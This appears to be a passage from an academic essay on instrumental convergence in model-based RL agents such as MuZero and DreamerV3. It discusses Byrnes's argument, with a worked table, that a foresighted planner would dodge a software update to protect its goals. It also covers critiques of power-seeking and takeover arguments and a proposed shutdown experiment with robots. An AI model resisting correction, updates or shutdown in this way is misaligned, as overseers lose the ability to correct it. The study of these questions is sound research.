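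A fixed reward predictor limits which goals an agent can have. It gives the same output whenever the latent state is the same, and it was trained to fit the rewards the agent received, so it can't reward an arbitrary sequence of twitches. The claim that a MuZero agent maximises predicted reward could therefore be false, and one can test it by comparing the predictor's outputs with the agent's moves. The restriction is looser for an agent with memory. DreamerV3's latent state summarises the past, so its reward predictor can respond to histories, which it must do to reward only the first log in Minecraft.

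Shah's point applies more strongly to a frozen DreamerV3 agent, because its policy network acts without the reward predictor. The predictor shows only what training pushed the policy towards.

### Protecting the value function

Byrnes adds protecting one's values from further training to the list of convergent goals. If a planner's world model came to include the process by which rewards edit its desires, the planner could foresee that its desires would change and that it would stop pursuing its current aims. Byrnes expects it to sabotage the process by default as soon as it can. He allows that the planner might instead come to value the editing process itself, which he considers one aspect of corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

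He compares this with his own desires. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually stopped him loving his children. So an agent need not protect all its desires equally.

As with Everitt and colleagues' agents, a planner has this reason to resist an update only if its planning takes into account how the update would change its later behaviour. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step of work, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a software update 20 steps away will make it stop doing this work. Avoiding the update takes 5 steps, during which the robot earns no reward.

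| Planner | Predicted return if it accepts the update | Predicted return if it dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees that it will stop working | 18.2 | 95.1 |
| Assumes that its present networks will choose every later move | 100 | 95.1 |

The planner in the top row avoids the update, and the one in the bottom row accepts it. MuZero's search works like the planner in the bottom row, although its value network may still learn an aversion to updates. Once training ends, neither agent has any further updates to resist.

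Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent would protect its goals. It matters less for the planner in the top row, which avoids the update because 95.1 is more than 18.2, whether or not rationality requires it to.

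Gallow's result in *Instrumental Divergence* is closer to Byrnes's. He finds that even if an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards preserving them. Because this is a bias rather than a requirement, his finding is compatible with the timing objection.

### What the philosophers dispute

Gallow finds other biases too, including one towards choices that leave less to chance. To see how this bias can arise, suppose the robot can choose between two rooms with guaranteed rewards and a lift that stops at one of two other rooms with equal probability, with all four rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The lift is worth the average of its two rooms, which is seldom very high, so it is the best choice for 7/24 of goals (29%), while each guaranteed room is best for 35%. MuZero would show the same bias if its deterministic model predicted the average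 reward for the lift.

None of this amounts to a drive to take over. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad himself says an argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the theorem supports at most the claim that agents which already pursue such goals would resist being switched off. He adds that power in the theorem's sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could use, for example, to save whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

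Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the method of counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. At the junction, splitting the parking bay into nine such states would make going left best for 9/12 of goals. Either designers can remove the danger by adding trivial states, or an intelligent agent would recognise that the states are similar and value them similarly, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

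For a trained MuZero agent, the encoder and the reward predictor determine which of these happens. If the encoder maps all nine sleeping states to one latent state, adding them changes nothing. If it maps them to different latent states, a predictor that responds to general features will still give them similar rewards. Both cases support Thorstad's doubts about counting and Turner's preference for features over states. They also suggest examining an agent's encoder and predictor directly.

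Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse values are possible, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them, and listing many more crimes he might have committed doesn't make that any likelier. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by considering only goals that fit the training, but they still treat those goals as equally likely.

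He is optimistic because he expects advanced agents to learn enough about morality from imperfect data to avoid the worst goals. He cites language models, which can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. This reason doesn't carry over to MuZero or Dreamer, whose networks learn from one task's observations and rewards. They are closer to the simple agents whose mistakes he sets aside. They are also far less able to do harm than the superintelligent agents in the argument he criticises.

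Other critics ask what it means for something to be useful for most goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that neither supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion. For MuZero, an action promotes the agent's goal if it raises the predicted return. What is useful to the agent can therefore be computed, but this doesn't show that the same actions would raise the predicted return of other agents.

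Tarsney holds that a result gives only limited support to instrumental convergence if it depends on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment. Krakovna and Kramar's result does, since it assumes non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a goal drawn at random from the compatible ones. Tarsney also argues that we often can't rank options by power. Similarly, Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't rank two actions when neither offers a copy of what the other offers.

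An experiment could test whether training picks at random among the goals that fit the data. Researchers would train 40 robots with different random starting weights on crate deliveries. They would also give the robots' world models reward-free recordings of an off switch and three unfamiliar rooms, so that the robots could predict how to reach all four but would never have received a reward there. They would then freeze the robots' weights and place each robot at the junction, with no way back to the warehouse. If training does pick goals at random and the other conditions hold, at most about 10 robots should switch themselves off. If all 40 make the same choice, the goals they learned depend more on how their networks generalise than on how many goals fit the data.
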